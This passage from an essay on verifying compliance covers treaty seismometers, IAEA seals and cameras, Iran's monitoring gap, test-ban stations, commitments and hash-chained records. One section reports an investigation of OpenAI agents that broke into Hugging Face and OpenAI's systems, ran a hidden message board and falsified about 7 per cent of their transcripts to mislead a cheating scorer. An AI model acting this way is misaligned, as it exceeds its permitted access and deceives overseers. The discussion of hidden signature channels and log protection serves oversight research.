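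A later version leaves the readings unencrypted and adds a digital signature. In *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, Omura describes a tamper-proof module in the seismometer that computes a short code from each block of data and encodes it with the secret key. The data and the signature go to both governments, and perhaps to a United Nations site. Each recipient computes the short code again and compares it with the signed one, and the two will not match if anyone has changed a single digit on the way.

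### Convincing a third party

The Americans would have made the secret key themselves and might have kept a copy. If they had announced that a station had recorded a Soviet test, the Soviets could have replied that the Americans had forged the recording, and a neutral government could not have told who was lying.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a system that chains two or more authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. In a simplified version, the Americans and the Soviets each put their own signing unit in the same sealed housing, and a record counts only if it carries both signatures. A neutral body could add a third. Everyone can read the data at all times, and an undetectable forgery would require all the participants to conspire.

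The chain also protects the evidence if a participant later tries to discredit it. A government caught testing might publish its own secret key and claim that anyone could have written the record. But the record would still carry the other signatures, which that government could not have made.

Simmons concluded that a "complete technical solution" was available, but he assumed that any cheating would be confined to the data. A signature shows that the seismometer produced a reading, but not that the seismometer was still in firm contact with the rock. If someone dug around it and packed the hole with foam, the station would still sign the false readings. Signatures also can't replace data that never arrived, though gaps are obvious if the station numbers its messages.

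### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons had already found a weakness on the certification side. The Soviets could read the data, but a signature looks like a random number, and some methods allow many valid signatures for the same reading. The builder of the instrument could choose among them to send a message. In Simmons's simplest case, every reading has two valid signatures, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Either passes the host's check, but a partner who knows the code learns one hidden bit. Some methods allow so many valid signatures that the hidden message can carry as much information as the open one.

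A hidden message of only a few digits can do harm. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) traces their discovery to an American plan of 1978 that would have let the Soviets check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan needed signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. Ten binary digits can give each of the 1,000 silos its own number, so a short hidden message could have told the Soviets where to aim.

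Some details of this story are uncertain. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) points out that Simmons wrote a fuller account about 20 years after the event, partly from old notes that he no longer understood. A reader of the blog doubts that the SALT II treaty would have required any cut in Minuteman missiles. Simmons demonstrated the weakness in the signatures mathematically, so it doesn't depend on the story.

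In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt (1988) proposed that the host relay each message and mix in its own random numbers. The receiver can still confirm where the message came from, but the random numbers scramble anything hidden in the sender's choices. Desmedt says this removes the problem almost completely. An instrument might still leak information through tiny variations in the timing of its signal, which needs a separate remedy. The host also receives the data first, so it can delay them, although it can't alter them without detection.

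### Seals and cameras

The IAEA has the most practice in leaving instruments on other people's property. Its simplest instrument is a metal seal. The agency first photographs the scratches on the inner surface of a small metal cap. An inspector then threads a wire through the lid of a container and closes the ends inside the cap. Later an inspector cuts the seal off and takes it away, and technicians compare the scratches with the photograph. The seal shows whether someone has opened the container but doesn't keep anyone out. Cameras often record the same place in case someone finds a way round the seal.

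Seals, cameras and visits are meant to give inspectors an unbroken record of where controlled items have been, known as continuity of knowledge. An inspector who counted 200 fuel assemblies into a store last year need not count them again if the record has no gaps. Where the risk is higher, the IAEA uses two devices that should not fail for the same reason. In the year to June 2025, it approved such a pair for a dry store in Brazil, according to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). It also approved routine data transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates, which reduces the need for inspectors to travel there.

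Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, explain that before the agency authorises an instrument, specialists look for ways to defeat it, assuming that the plant's operator is cheating with the state's help. According to Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, this adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and has probably obtained a copy to practise on. It can make an exact replacement for any enclosure it damages. Without tampering with the instrument itself, it can also change what is measured, for example by putting shielding in front of a radiation detector.

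Sensors, cables carrying unsigned data and stored keys must sit inside enclosures that show any attempt to open them. At one plant, the designers ran long cables from the sensors to the electronics without protection. Nobody noticed until the plant was complete, so workers had to fit several hundred metres of special conduit with sealed junction boxes, and inspectors had to keep checking the conduit and seals. Tolk and colleagues recommend signing data as close to the sensor as possible, because signed data can safely travel over an ordinary cable. In at least one installation, signed data travel over the host country's own network and are stored on its computers.

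The agency's budget has not kept pace with its work, and plant operators often have their own cameras and scales that measure the same things as the agency's. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) considers sharing equipment at plants that will seal spent nuclear fuel into canisters for burial. The cranes there already weigh everything they lift. A record of weights and movements would show whether all the fuel that entered the plant left it in a canister. The record has to be right because nobody will dig up a canister to check. Sandia has built a device that sits on the operator's cable near the sensor and sends inspectors a signed copy of all the data that passes. It has tested the device at the Springfields nuclear site in England.

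Sharing instruments saves money, spares inspectors some exposure to radiation and can yield data that the agency could not obtain with its own equipment. But an operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs will find deception easier, and other governments may doubt findings that rest on the operator's machine. The agency seals the shared instrument, and the operator may not open it without an inspector present, even to repair a fault.

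The agency also holds the data back until the operator has made its declaration. To see why, suppose that a tank contains 100 kilograms of nuclear material and the instrument, which is slightly inaccurate, reads 97. An operator who sees the reading first can remove 3 kilograms, declare 97 and match the instrument perfectly. (The operator could instead publish a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes its figure without revealing it, before it sees the data.)

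Operators sometimes ask the agency why it doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust operators want would usually let them alter the equipment or the data, so the agency's conclusions would no longer be independent. People also ask whether anyone has ever tampered with the agency's instruments. Tolk and Zendel write that the only valid answer is "I don't know" if the instruments lack proper protection.

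### The gap in Iran's record

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the IAEA monitored nuclear material and also put cameras in the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges, so a full count of those a government has made limits what it can hide.

In February 2021, almost three years after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran stopped applying the agreement's extra monitoring measures. The International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras kept running, but Iran kept the recordings. It said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions within three months, and would otherwise erase them. Iran and the agency extended the arrangement, and from September the agency's inspectors could service the cameras and replace the memory cards, which stayed in Iran under joint seals. The agency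 had built the cameras, and nobody could secretly edit the recordings, but the agency could not view them.

The recordings were not safe either. In June 2021 sabotage at a workshop in Karaj destroyed one of the agency's cameras. Inspectors later examined the remains and found that the memory card was missing. A year after the sabotage, when the agency's board criticised Iran over undeclared nuclear material, Iran had 27 cameras removed. About 40 others stayed in place under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement.

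The IAEA could still measure the enriched uranium at Iran's declared plants, but it could not check how many centrifuges Iran had made. If inspectors found 1,000 new machines in a plant, they could not tell whether the workshops had made 1,000 or 1,300. If Iran had released every recording, the agency could have counted production up to June 2022, apart from the gap at Karaj. After that, it would have had to rely largely on Iran's own production records. In May 2025 the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their main parts and would not be able to restore it.

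Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. A new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency, and its inspectors left in early July. They returned to some undamaged sites from August, and in September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran declared that agreement void in November, after the agency's board demanded a full account of the uranium. By then inspectors had not entered the bombed enrichment plants or checked the stockpile for five months. The agency said it had lost continuity of knowledge about the material, and the fighting in 2026 will have made that harder to restore.

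The uranium could in principle be easier to account for than the centrifuges. If Iran presented 440 kilograms, inspectors could weigh it, but they could not tell a complete set of centrifuges from one with 300 missing. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, however, so a shortfall would be hard to interpret.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The first American seismometers near the main Soviet test site belonged to private scientists. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By July a team largely from the University of California had an instrument running at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the test site, and two more stations followed. In the same period, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, was examining how small an explosion seismologists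 could monitor with confidence and what stations inside the Soviet Union would add.

The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in 1985, so at first there were none to record. The scientists could still measure how quiet the ground was and how well it carried vibrations. When testing resumed in February 1987, Soviet officials required the scientists to switch the stations off during tests. As a check on testing, the project failed the last of the five questions, but it showed that Moscow would accept American instruments on Soviet soil, which many people in Washington had doubted.

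The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but most of its planned monitoring network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories is complete. Seismic stations are the largest group, with 170 planned, according to Earth Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. Other stations detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and some sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a 2002 National Academy of Sciences report, rates seismic stations, radioactivity detectors and satellite pictures as the major means of detecting underground tests. Seismometers detect that the ground shook, and radioactive gas, if any escapes, can show that the cause was nuclear.

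Sandia also advised on the network's security. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos also wanted signatures on the commands sent to stations, since a false command could turn one off, and wanted stations to keep recent data for a while in case a transmission failed. His paper did not resolve the risk that the International Data Centre in Vienna, which receives the data, might become a single point of failure. Member states can now check the centre's work because they can obtain the stations' raw data as well as the centre's analysis. In a demonstration that Sandia described in *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999), a station signed its data, and a data centre verified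 the data and replaced the station's keys remotely.

Signing a station's data does not prevent the station from being shut off. The host country usually runs the stations on its territory, so it can stop them from sending data. On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a weapons accident at Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people and released radiation. Two Russian radioactivity stations stopped sending data within days, and two more followed. Russia replied that sending the data was voluntary, which was correct because the treaty was not in force.

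The test-ban organisation says that its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. In some regions it can detect much smaller ones. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, so nobody can fully verify compliance with these instruments alone. A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

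A dispute in 2026 concerned an event below that threshold. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used this muffling method to hide others. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. China denied the accusation. Later that month another American official said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near China's test site that looked like an explosion.

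The organisation then confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation said it could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone. This is consistent with a very small or well-muffled test, but also with no test at all, so the published seismic record doesn't prove the American accusation. An on-site inspection might have helped, but inspections under the treaty can't begin until it is in force.

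Still, the dispute was easier for outsiders to check than the one over the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, because other governments and independent seismologists could examine the signals from a station that neither the United States nor China ran.

### When China automated its pollution monitors

China's air-pollution figures allow a rough estimate of how much it matters who handles the data. Local governments used to collect the readings and report them to higher officials, who judged those governments partly on the results. From about 2012, the central government installed automatic monitors that sent it the readings directly, and it published them in real time.

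Michael Greenstone and three colleagues studied the switch to automated air monitoring in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Cities automated on different days, so the researchers compared readings just before and just after each switch, making 654 comparisons in all. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. Actual pollution is unlikely to have jumped that much on so many different switch dates. If the new figures were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution (35 parts in 135).

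The rise was larger in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, which fits under-reporting better than a change of equipment, although some of it could have come from the new instruments measuring differently. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the false figures probably led some of them to go without protection.

Automation stopped local officials from handling the data, but they could still get to the monitors. In 2016 officials in the city of Xi'an got into monitoring stations and stuffed cotton into the air intakes, so the monitors worked correctly but measured filtered air. Staff at the national monitoring centre noticed the odd readings, and a court later sent several of the officials to prison.

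### Sensors for limits A and B

Limit A, the ban on armed units inside a named territory, is the easier of the two to monitor with instruments, because the overseers can put them where the institution is not supposed to be. Residents could keep a roadside sensor on a barn or a school roof. A buried cable detects heavy vehicles and triggers a camera, which helps to tell an armoured car from a grain lorry. The sensors would miss units that crossed the fields or flew in, so satellites and residents would still have to watch for those.

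Suppose 12 roads lead into the territory and each sensor is out of order on 5 per cent of days. With one sensor per road, at least one road is unwatched on 46 per cent of days. With two sensors per road that fail independently, the figure falls to about 3 per cent, or 11 days a year. The improvement disappears if both sensors use the same mast and power line, because one cut would disable both.

Limit B, the cap of 500 armed drones, needs instruments on the institution's own sites. Seals work for drones in storage. If 300 of the 470 declared drones sit in sealed hangars, inspectors can check the seals and count only the other 170. Cameras at the hangar doors could record drones entering and leaving. An electronic tag on every drone would be more precise, but a tag that broadcasts its position would help the institution's enemies, and an undeclared drone would have no tag.

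| | Roadside sensor for limit A | Hangar-door camera for limit B |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | Two makers in different countries | A maker the overseers choose; the institution may dismantle samples |
| Who powers it? | Solar panel and battery | The institution's supply, with a week's battery |
| Who can touch it? | The resident and the overseers' technicians | Nobody, unless an inspector is present |
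| Who receives its data first? | The overseers and two rival governments | The overseers; the institution after it has filed its declaration |
| Who can switch it off? | The resident, or anyone who breaks it | The institution, by cutting the line or covering the lens |

The institution can certify the cameras without trusting their maker by taking samples apart. The overseers deliver ten identical cameras. The institution picks five at random to dismantle and lets the overseers install the rest. If two of the ten contained a hidden transmitter, the institution would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming its engineers could recognise a transmitter.

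The timing of the data is harder to settle. The institution wants to see at once what the camera sent, while the overseers want its declaration first, so that it can't adjust its figures to whatever the camera missed. With monthly declarations, the institution would face the same wait that made the early plan for Soviet seismic stations unattractive. Weekly declarations would shorten it at the price of more paperwork. (The same bargaining would arise over sensors in the data centres that run the institution's AI.)

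The founders should also decide in advance what happens when a camera stops recording. The institution would usually have an innocent explanation, such as a storm, and the overseers could rarely disprove it. So after any gap longer than an hour, whatever the cause, they could count the drones at all 40 sites the next morning. A full count can replace a lost record of the drones at those sites, but it can't show whether 20 others left for an undeclared site while the camera was off.

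## Checking the institution's records against records it cannot change

A camera at a hangar door may show a drone leaving for a strike, but not whether a named human approved the strike first. Limit D depends on that approval, and the only lasting trace of it is usually a record the institution itself makes. Overseers therefore have to work out whether they can believe the institution's records. Three researchers had much the same task in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

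### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out what the agents did and the terms on which OpenAI let them look. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. The terms were these:

- OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. The team could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or how far the agents got into its own systems.
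- OpenAI offered two days on its premises and then invited the team back twice, which made six days in all.
- The team worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' hidden message board. It could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems.
- About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that the team could not question or test. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
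- The team could always describe the scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes.

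Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they had a motive to change what it would find. All the falsified entries that the team found were small tests and easy to spot, but the team could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

The copy of the message board had a similar weakness, because agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held the board by 19 July and OpenAI didn't make the copy until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy much, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed. In October METR argued that AI developers should treat the tools that record their systems' actions as security-critical infrastructure.

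The three researchers could not read all this in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation had run on the same model. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but they had to take much of the analysis on trust and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

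### Tracing a hundred messages

The team could test whether the transcripts were complete because the board was a second record of the same events. When an agent posted a message, it should appear on the board, and the act of posting should appear in the agent's transcript.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the team drew 100 messages from the board at random and used software to look for the transcript behind each one. The results suggested that the set held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated the share at about 30 per cent. Someone who read only those transcripts would have missed most of the relevant activity and might not have realised it.

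OpenAI had earlier passed over a proposal for fuller data, on the grounds that assembling it would take too long. After the test it supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had picked out by a simpler rule. The new set contained every transcript from the attack period, for the two models involved, that mentioned the board's address. The team drew another 100 messages. This time the software found the exact action behind 93 of them and traced six more to a particular agent without finding the action. (The published breakdown of the 100 messages adds up to 101, so one of its figures is off by one.)

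Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing a small part, so the team estimated that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself. The team was slightly too confident in the first figure, because even if 99 messages out of 100 trace back to an agent in the set, the true share could be as low as about 95 per cent.

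Because the test starts from the board, it also can't reveal an agent that never posted there. The agents exchanged some messages elsewhere, although the team thought these were a small minority. OpenAI also supplied both records. To hide an agent, someone at the company would have had to remove its transcript, its messages and other agents' replies to them. That is harder than removing only the transcript, but the company had access to all three.

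Hugging Face had a record that OpenAI could not edit. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues relied on Hugging Face's timeline for some technical details, and the transcripts matched that timeline on when Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Tracing a random sample of the 17,600 actions back to the transcripts would have been a stronger test, at least for the attack itself.

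### The dispute over independence

*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI "dictated the terms" and limited the investigation to one week. The agreed period was longer, but virtually all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the reporters that the investigation had covered only a small part of the incident and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, noted that outsiders gain access to nuclear and aircraft systems, though the makers of those systems also have trade secrets to protect.

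Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI whether it had denied the team any information it requested. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had asked OpenAI to release its logs. OpenAI referred him to the outside investigation, among other documents, and Casar called the answer insufficient. A narrow outside report can do some harm if the company offers it as a substitute for the evidence.

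Wijk and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions, and they credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

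Much of the criticism concerns questions the team wasn't allowed to ask, so it doesn't undermine the answers to the questions it did ask. The right to redact is a bigger problem for those answers. Readers can't check the assurance that nothing important is missing, and it comes from people who want the company to invite them back. Still, the team could say publicly how incomplete its evidence was, and OpenAI supplied better evidence after the team measured the gap. METR wants more access than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

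In November OpenAI agreed terms with four outside assessors for another round of work. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. This rule could keep an employee's account from being published if nobody else can confirm it, but it also produces signed statements that later evidence may contradict. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for security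 or intellectual property reasons.

None of these terms would reveal whether someone had altered a record before the outsiders arrived. Fifteen American states told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. But if a company quietly edits a file despite such an order, the states may have no way to tell.

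### Fixing a record before anyone asks for it

A cryptographic commitment would let them tell. Suppose Rao, an officer of the invented institution, approves a strike, and the record reads "Rao, square 4471, 3 May, 06:00 to 12:00". Software adds a long random number to the record and puts the whole text through a hash function, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short code. The institution sends the overseers only this code, say 9c41e7, and they note that it arrived at 05:40.

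After the strike, the institution hands over the record and the random number. The overseers put them through the same formula and should get 9c41e7. If someone has meanwhile changed square 4471 to 4472, the formula will give an entirely different code, such as 20bd58. (These codes are invented, and a forger could find a second text to match a code this short. Real ones usually have 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to do it.)

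The random number keeps the approval secret until the institution reveals it. Nobody can run the formula backwards, but without the random number an enemy who stole the code could try every possible approval until one matched. If the institution has 50 approving officers, 10,000 map squares and four periods in a day, there are only 2 million possible approvals for 3 May, which an ordinary computer could test in seconds. With the random number, the enemy would have to guess that too.

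The institution might also want to remove an entry. To prevent this, the overseers can number the codes as they arrive and require each new record to include the previous code. If someone replaces entry 212, its code changes, so entry 213 and all later entries no longer match. The overseers could also cheat by rewriting the whole list, unless they regularly publish the latest code where many people will keep a copy. The American company Surety began doing this in 1995, using a classified advertisement in *The New York Times*.

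A commitment shows only that nobody has changed a record since the institution lodged its code. If OpenAI had lodged a code for every transcript each hour, the investigators could have ruled out most later editing by the company or its agents. They would still have been left with 96 transcripts containing falsified entries, because those entries were false from the start.

### A sealed record of every attack

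Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, suggested using such codes in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Their ban would require a human to decide on every attack. Inspectors can't check this by examining the weapons, because a drone that waits for an operator's order may differ from one that chooses its own targets only in software that technicians can replace in minutes.

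Gubrud and Altmann proposed that states keep a record of each engagement, including evidence such as the images the operator saw and the operator's actions at the controls. Because the record might reveal how good its sensors are, the state would keep it and store only a code computed from it in a place where the state could not change the code. If the treaty's inspectors later suspected that a weapon had acted by itself, they could ask for the record of that attack and check it against the code.

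If a missile hits a bus at 14:10 and survivors report it, the state has to produce a record that matches a code from that afternoon. Without the codes, it could spend weeks composing a record of a careful human decision. If it can't produce a matching record, it has failed to show that a human was in control. The inspectors don't need to prove that the software acted alone, because the burden of proof falls on the state, as it fell on the missile plant at Votkinsk.

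The time allowed for lodging the code matters because a state with a week could stage a video of an operator at a console, and by 2026 it could have software generate one in minutes. Limit D is stricter than the physicists' proposal because it requires approval before the attack, so the overseers can reject any code that arrives afterwards. The physicists' proposal also depends on someone noticing the attack. If a state never records an engagement, it won't have to defend a false record unless evidence from a survivor or a satellite gives the inspectors a reason to ask.

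### Secret surveillance orders

With surveillance, the public may also need to check decisions it isn't allowed to read. American magistrate judges issue orders that let investigators obtain people's phone and email records, usually in secret so that suspects don't find out. One of these judges, Stephen Smith, estimated that they issued more than 30,000 such orders in 2006. Many stay secret long after the investigation ends.

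Jonathan Frankle and four colleagues designed a way to oversee these orders in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). It has four parts:

1. When a judge issues an order, the judge posts a commitment to it on a public list that nobody can edit. The investigators and the phone or internet company also post commitments to what they asked for and what they handed over.
2. The investigators and the company add a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a reader that hidden data meet a stated condition without revealing the data. It could show, for example, that the investigators demanded nothing that the order didn't allow.
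3. The courts jointly calculate totals, such as the number of orders in a year, without disclosing any single court's figures.
4. When the period of secrecy ends, the court publishes the order, and anyone can check it against the commitment.

The joint calculation is easy to follow with small numbers. Suppose three courts have issued 12, 30 and 8 orders. The first court splits 12 into three random parts, say 5, 9 and −2, keeps the 5 and sends one of the others to each of the other courts. The second court splits 30 into 10, 4 and 16, and the third splits 8 into −3, 6 and 5. Each court adds up the parts it now holds and publishes the result:

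- First court: 5 + 10 − 3 = 12
- Second court: 9 + 4 + 6 = 19
- Third court: −2 + 16 + 5 = 19

The three results add up to 50, the true total, but no court has had to reveal its own figure. Frankle and his colleagues built a version of this that follows the hierarchy of the American courts, and found it fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

The scheme is useful mainly because a judge, an agency and a company each post their own commitments. If the companies post commitments for 60 disclosures and the judges for only 50 orders, outsiders can see that ten disclosures need explaining, even though they can't read any of them. An agency and a company could still hide a disclosure by agreeing not to post commitments for it.

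Overseers of limit E, the ban on surveillance of political organisations, could use the scheme when the institution obtains messages from a telephone company. It would help much less in a case like the Section 702 dispute, where analysts used unlogged tools to filter messages their agency already held. No judge or company takes part in such a search, so nobody outside the agency has a record to compare with the agency's own.

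### Iraq's missing growth medium

A company that sells something to an institution keeps its own record of the sale. UN inspectors used such records to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq said it had done only a little defensive research on biological weapons. Inspectors visited Al Hakam, its main plant for producing germs, several times. Iraq told them the plant made animal feed, and its fermenters could have been used for either feed or germs. By early 1995 the inspectors had begun asking foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq, reportedly with help from Israeli intelligence. The sales included growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria.

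The companies' records showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of the medium in 1988. Iraq said that it was for hospitals, which use small amounts to diagnose infections. But its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was nearly two centuries' supply of a product that spoils after a few years. Much of it had also come in large drums, while hospitals generally buy small packets because the medium deteriorates quickly once a container is opened.

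Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of the growth medium. Its officials said they had sent it to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it in 1991. The inspectors did not believe this and told the Security Council so in April 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced germs and toxins for weapons. It admitted having put them into weapons only in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

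Iraq fully controlled its own files and what inspectors saw at Al Hakam, but it could not change an invoice in Europe. The comparison also only required inspectors to ask Iraq to explain a difference between two numbers, not to find a weapon. Each bad explanation made an innocent one less likely.

The same method later misled people. Iraq said that it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but it had kept few records of this, and inspectors were never able to account for all the material. In January 2003 Hans Blix told the Security Council that Iraq's latest declaration had left out about 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, enough to make some 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stocks of biological weapons. A supplier's records can show that a buyer's account is wrong or incomplete, but not what happened to the goods.

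Overseers of limit B could apply the method to batteries. Suppose each armed drone needs four new batteries a year. The institution's 470 declared drones would then need 1,880. If its suppliers sold it 2,800, enough for 700 drones, the institution would have to explain the difference. If it says the extra batteries replaced ones that wore out early or are in storage, the overseers can ask to see the worn-out ones or count the stock. The check would fail if the institution bought batteries through a front company or made its own.

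### Checking limit D

The rewritten limit D requires a named human to lodge an approval in the overseers' registry before each strike, for one place and at most six hours. If the approver lodges it as a commitment, a thief who breaks into the registry learns nothing about future targets. The check could then work like this:

1. The approver writes the approval in two parts. The first gives the name, place and period, and the second gives the reasons and the images that the approver saw. The approver signs both with a device that the overseers issued.
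2. The institution sends a code for each part to the registry, which numbers the codes and stamps them with the time. A copy goes to a second registry in another country.
3. The overseers compile their own list of strikes from residents, hospitals and satellite pictures, without looking at the institution's list.
4. For every strike on either list, the institution opens the first part of one approval. The place and period must match, the code must have arrived before the strike, and no approval may cover two strikes.
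5. The overseers pick some approvals at random, including unused ones, and have the institution open the second part as well. They question those approvers in private.

Opening only a sample of the second parts limits how much the overseers learn about the institution's sources and methods. It also keeps the amount of material small enough for a few people to read themselves, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do.

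Suppose the institution declares 47 strikes in May and the overseers count 44, with 41 on both lists. For two of the three strikes that are only on the overseers' list, the institution opens approvals that it lodged in time and apologises for the clerical error. For the third, it claims that somebody else dropped the bomb. The overseers will need weapon fragments or the drones' flight records to settle that claim.

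The overlap between the lists also allows a rough estimate of how many strikes are on neither. The institution's list has 41 of the 44 strikes that the overseers found. If it includes the same share of the strikes they did not find, the true total is 47 × 44 ÷ 41, or about 50.4. The two lists together contain 50 strikes, so probably none, or perhaps one, is missing from both. (Researchers estimated the number of American police killings in 2015 in the same way.) But the estimate assumes that a strike missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. An institution that wanted to hide strikes would carry them out where the overseers have no witnesses. Those strikes would be on neither list, and the estimate would still be 50.4.

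The institution could also cheat with the codes by lodging sealed approvals for every place and time. If its area of operations has 100 map squares, 400 approvals a day would cover each square for all four six-hour periods. It could then bomb any target and open the approval that matched. The overseers would notice 12,000 codes in a month with 47 strikes, and a random sample would include approvals for strikes that nobody had planned. The founders could prevent this by allowing no more than, say, three unused approvals for each strike. They would need to allow some because a careful commander cancels some strikes.

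A false record lodged on time is harder to catch. The institution's software could enter Rao's name on an approval she never saw, and the code would still match. The signing device helps only if Rao keeps it with her instead of leaving it plugged in. The overseers can also check the records against Rao's memory. Each month they could use equipment that the institution doesn't control to send her a list of the approvals in her name. If the list has 30 approvals and she recognises 18, the other 12 need investigation. But if she fears for her job, she may confirm all 30.

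Rao may also give a real approval based on false information. Suppose the software shows her pictures of an armed convoy and she approves the strike, but the vehicles were carrying wedding guests. The institution has still kept limit D, because a named human approved the strike in advance. If the overseers' sample includes this approval, they can at least compare the pictures she saw with what witnesses found on the road.

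Rao could also satisfy limit D by signing every request without reading it, even under a daily maximum. The overseers could test her with invented requests that a careful person would refuse, such as a strike on a working hospital, and have her replaced if she approved them. They would have to be certain that the drones could not act on a test approval, and they would have to stop the institution from telling her which requests were tests.

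The registry also creates a military risk. If the institution may not strike without lodging a code, an enemy who jams its link to the registry can stop it from striking. An exception for broken links would let the institution claim a broken link whenever it wanted to skip approval. The founders could give approvers several independent links to the registry, and accept that an enemy might occasionally cut them all.

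## How many checks are enough, and what to do when access is refused

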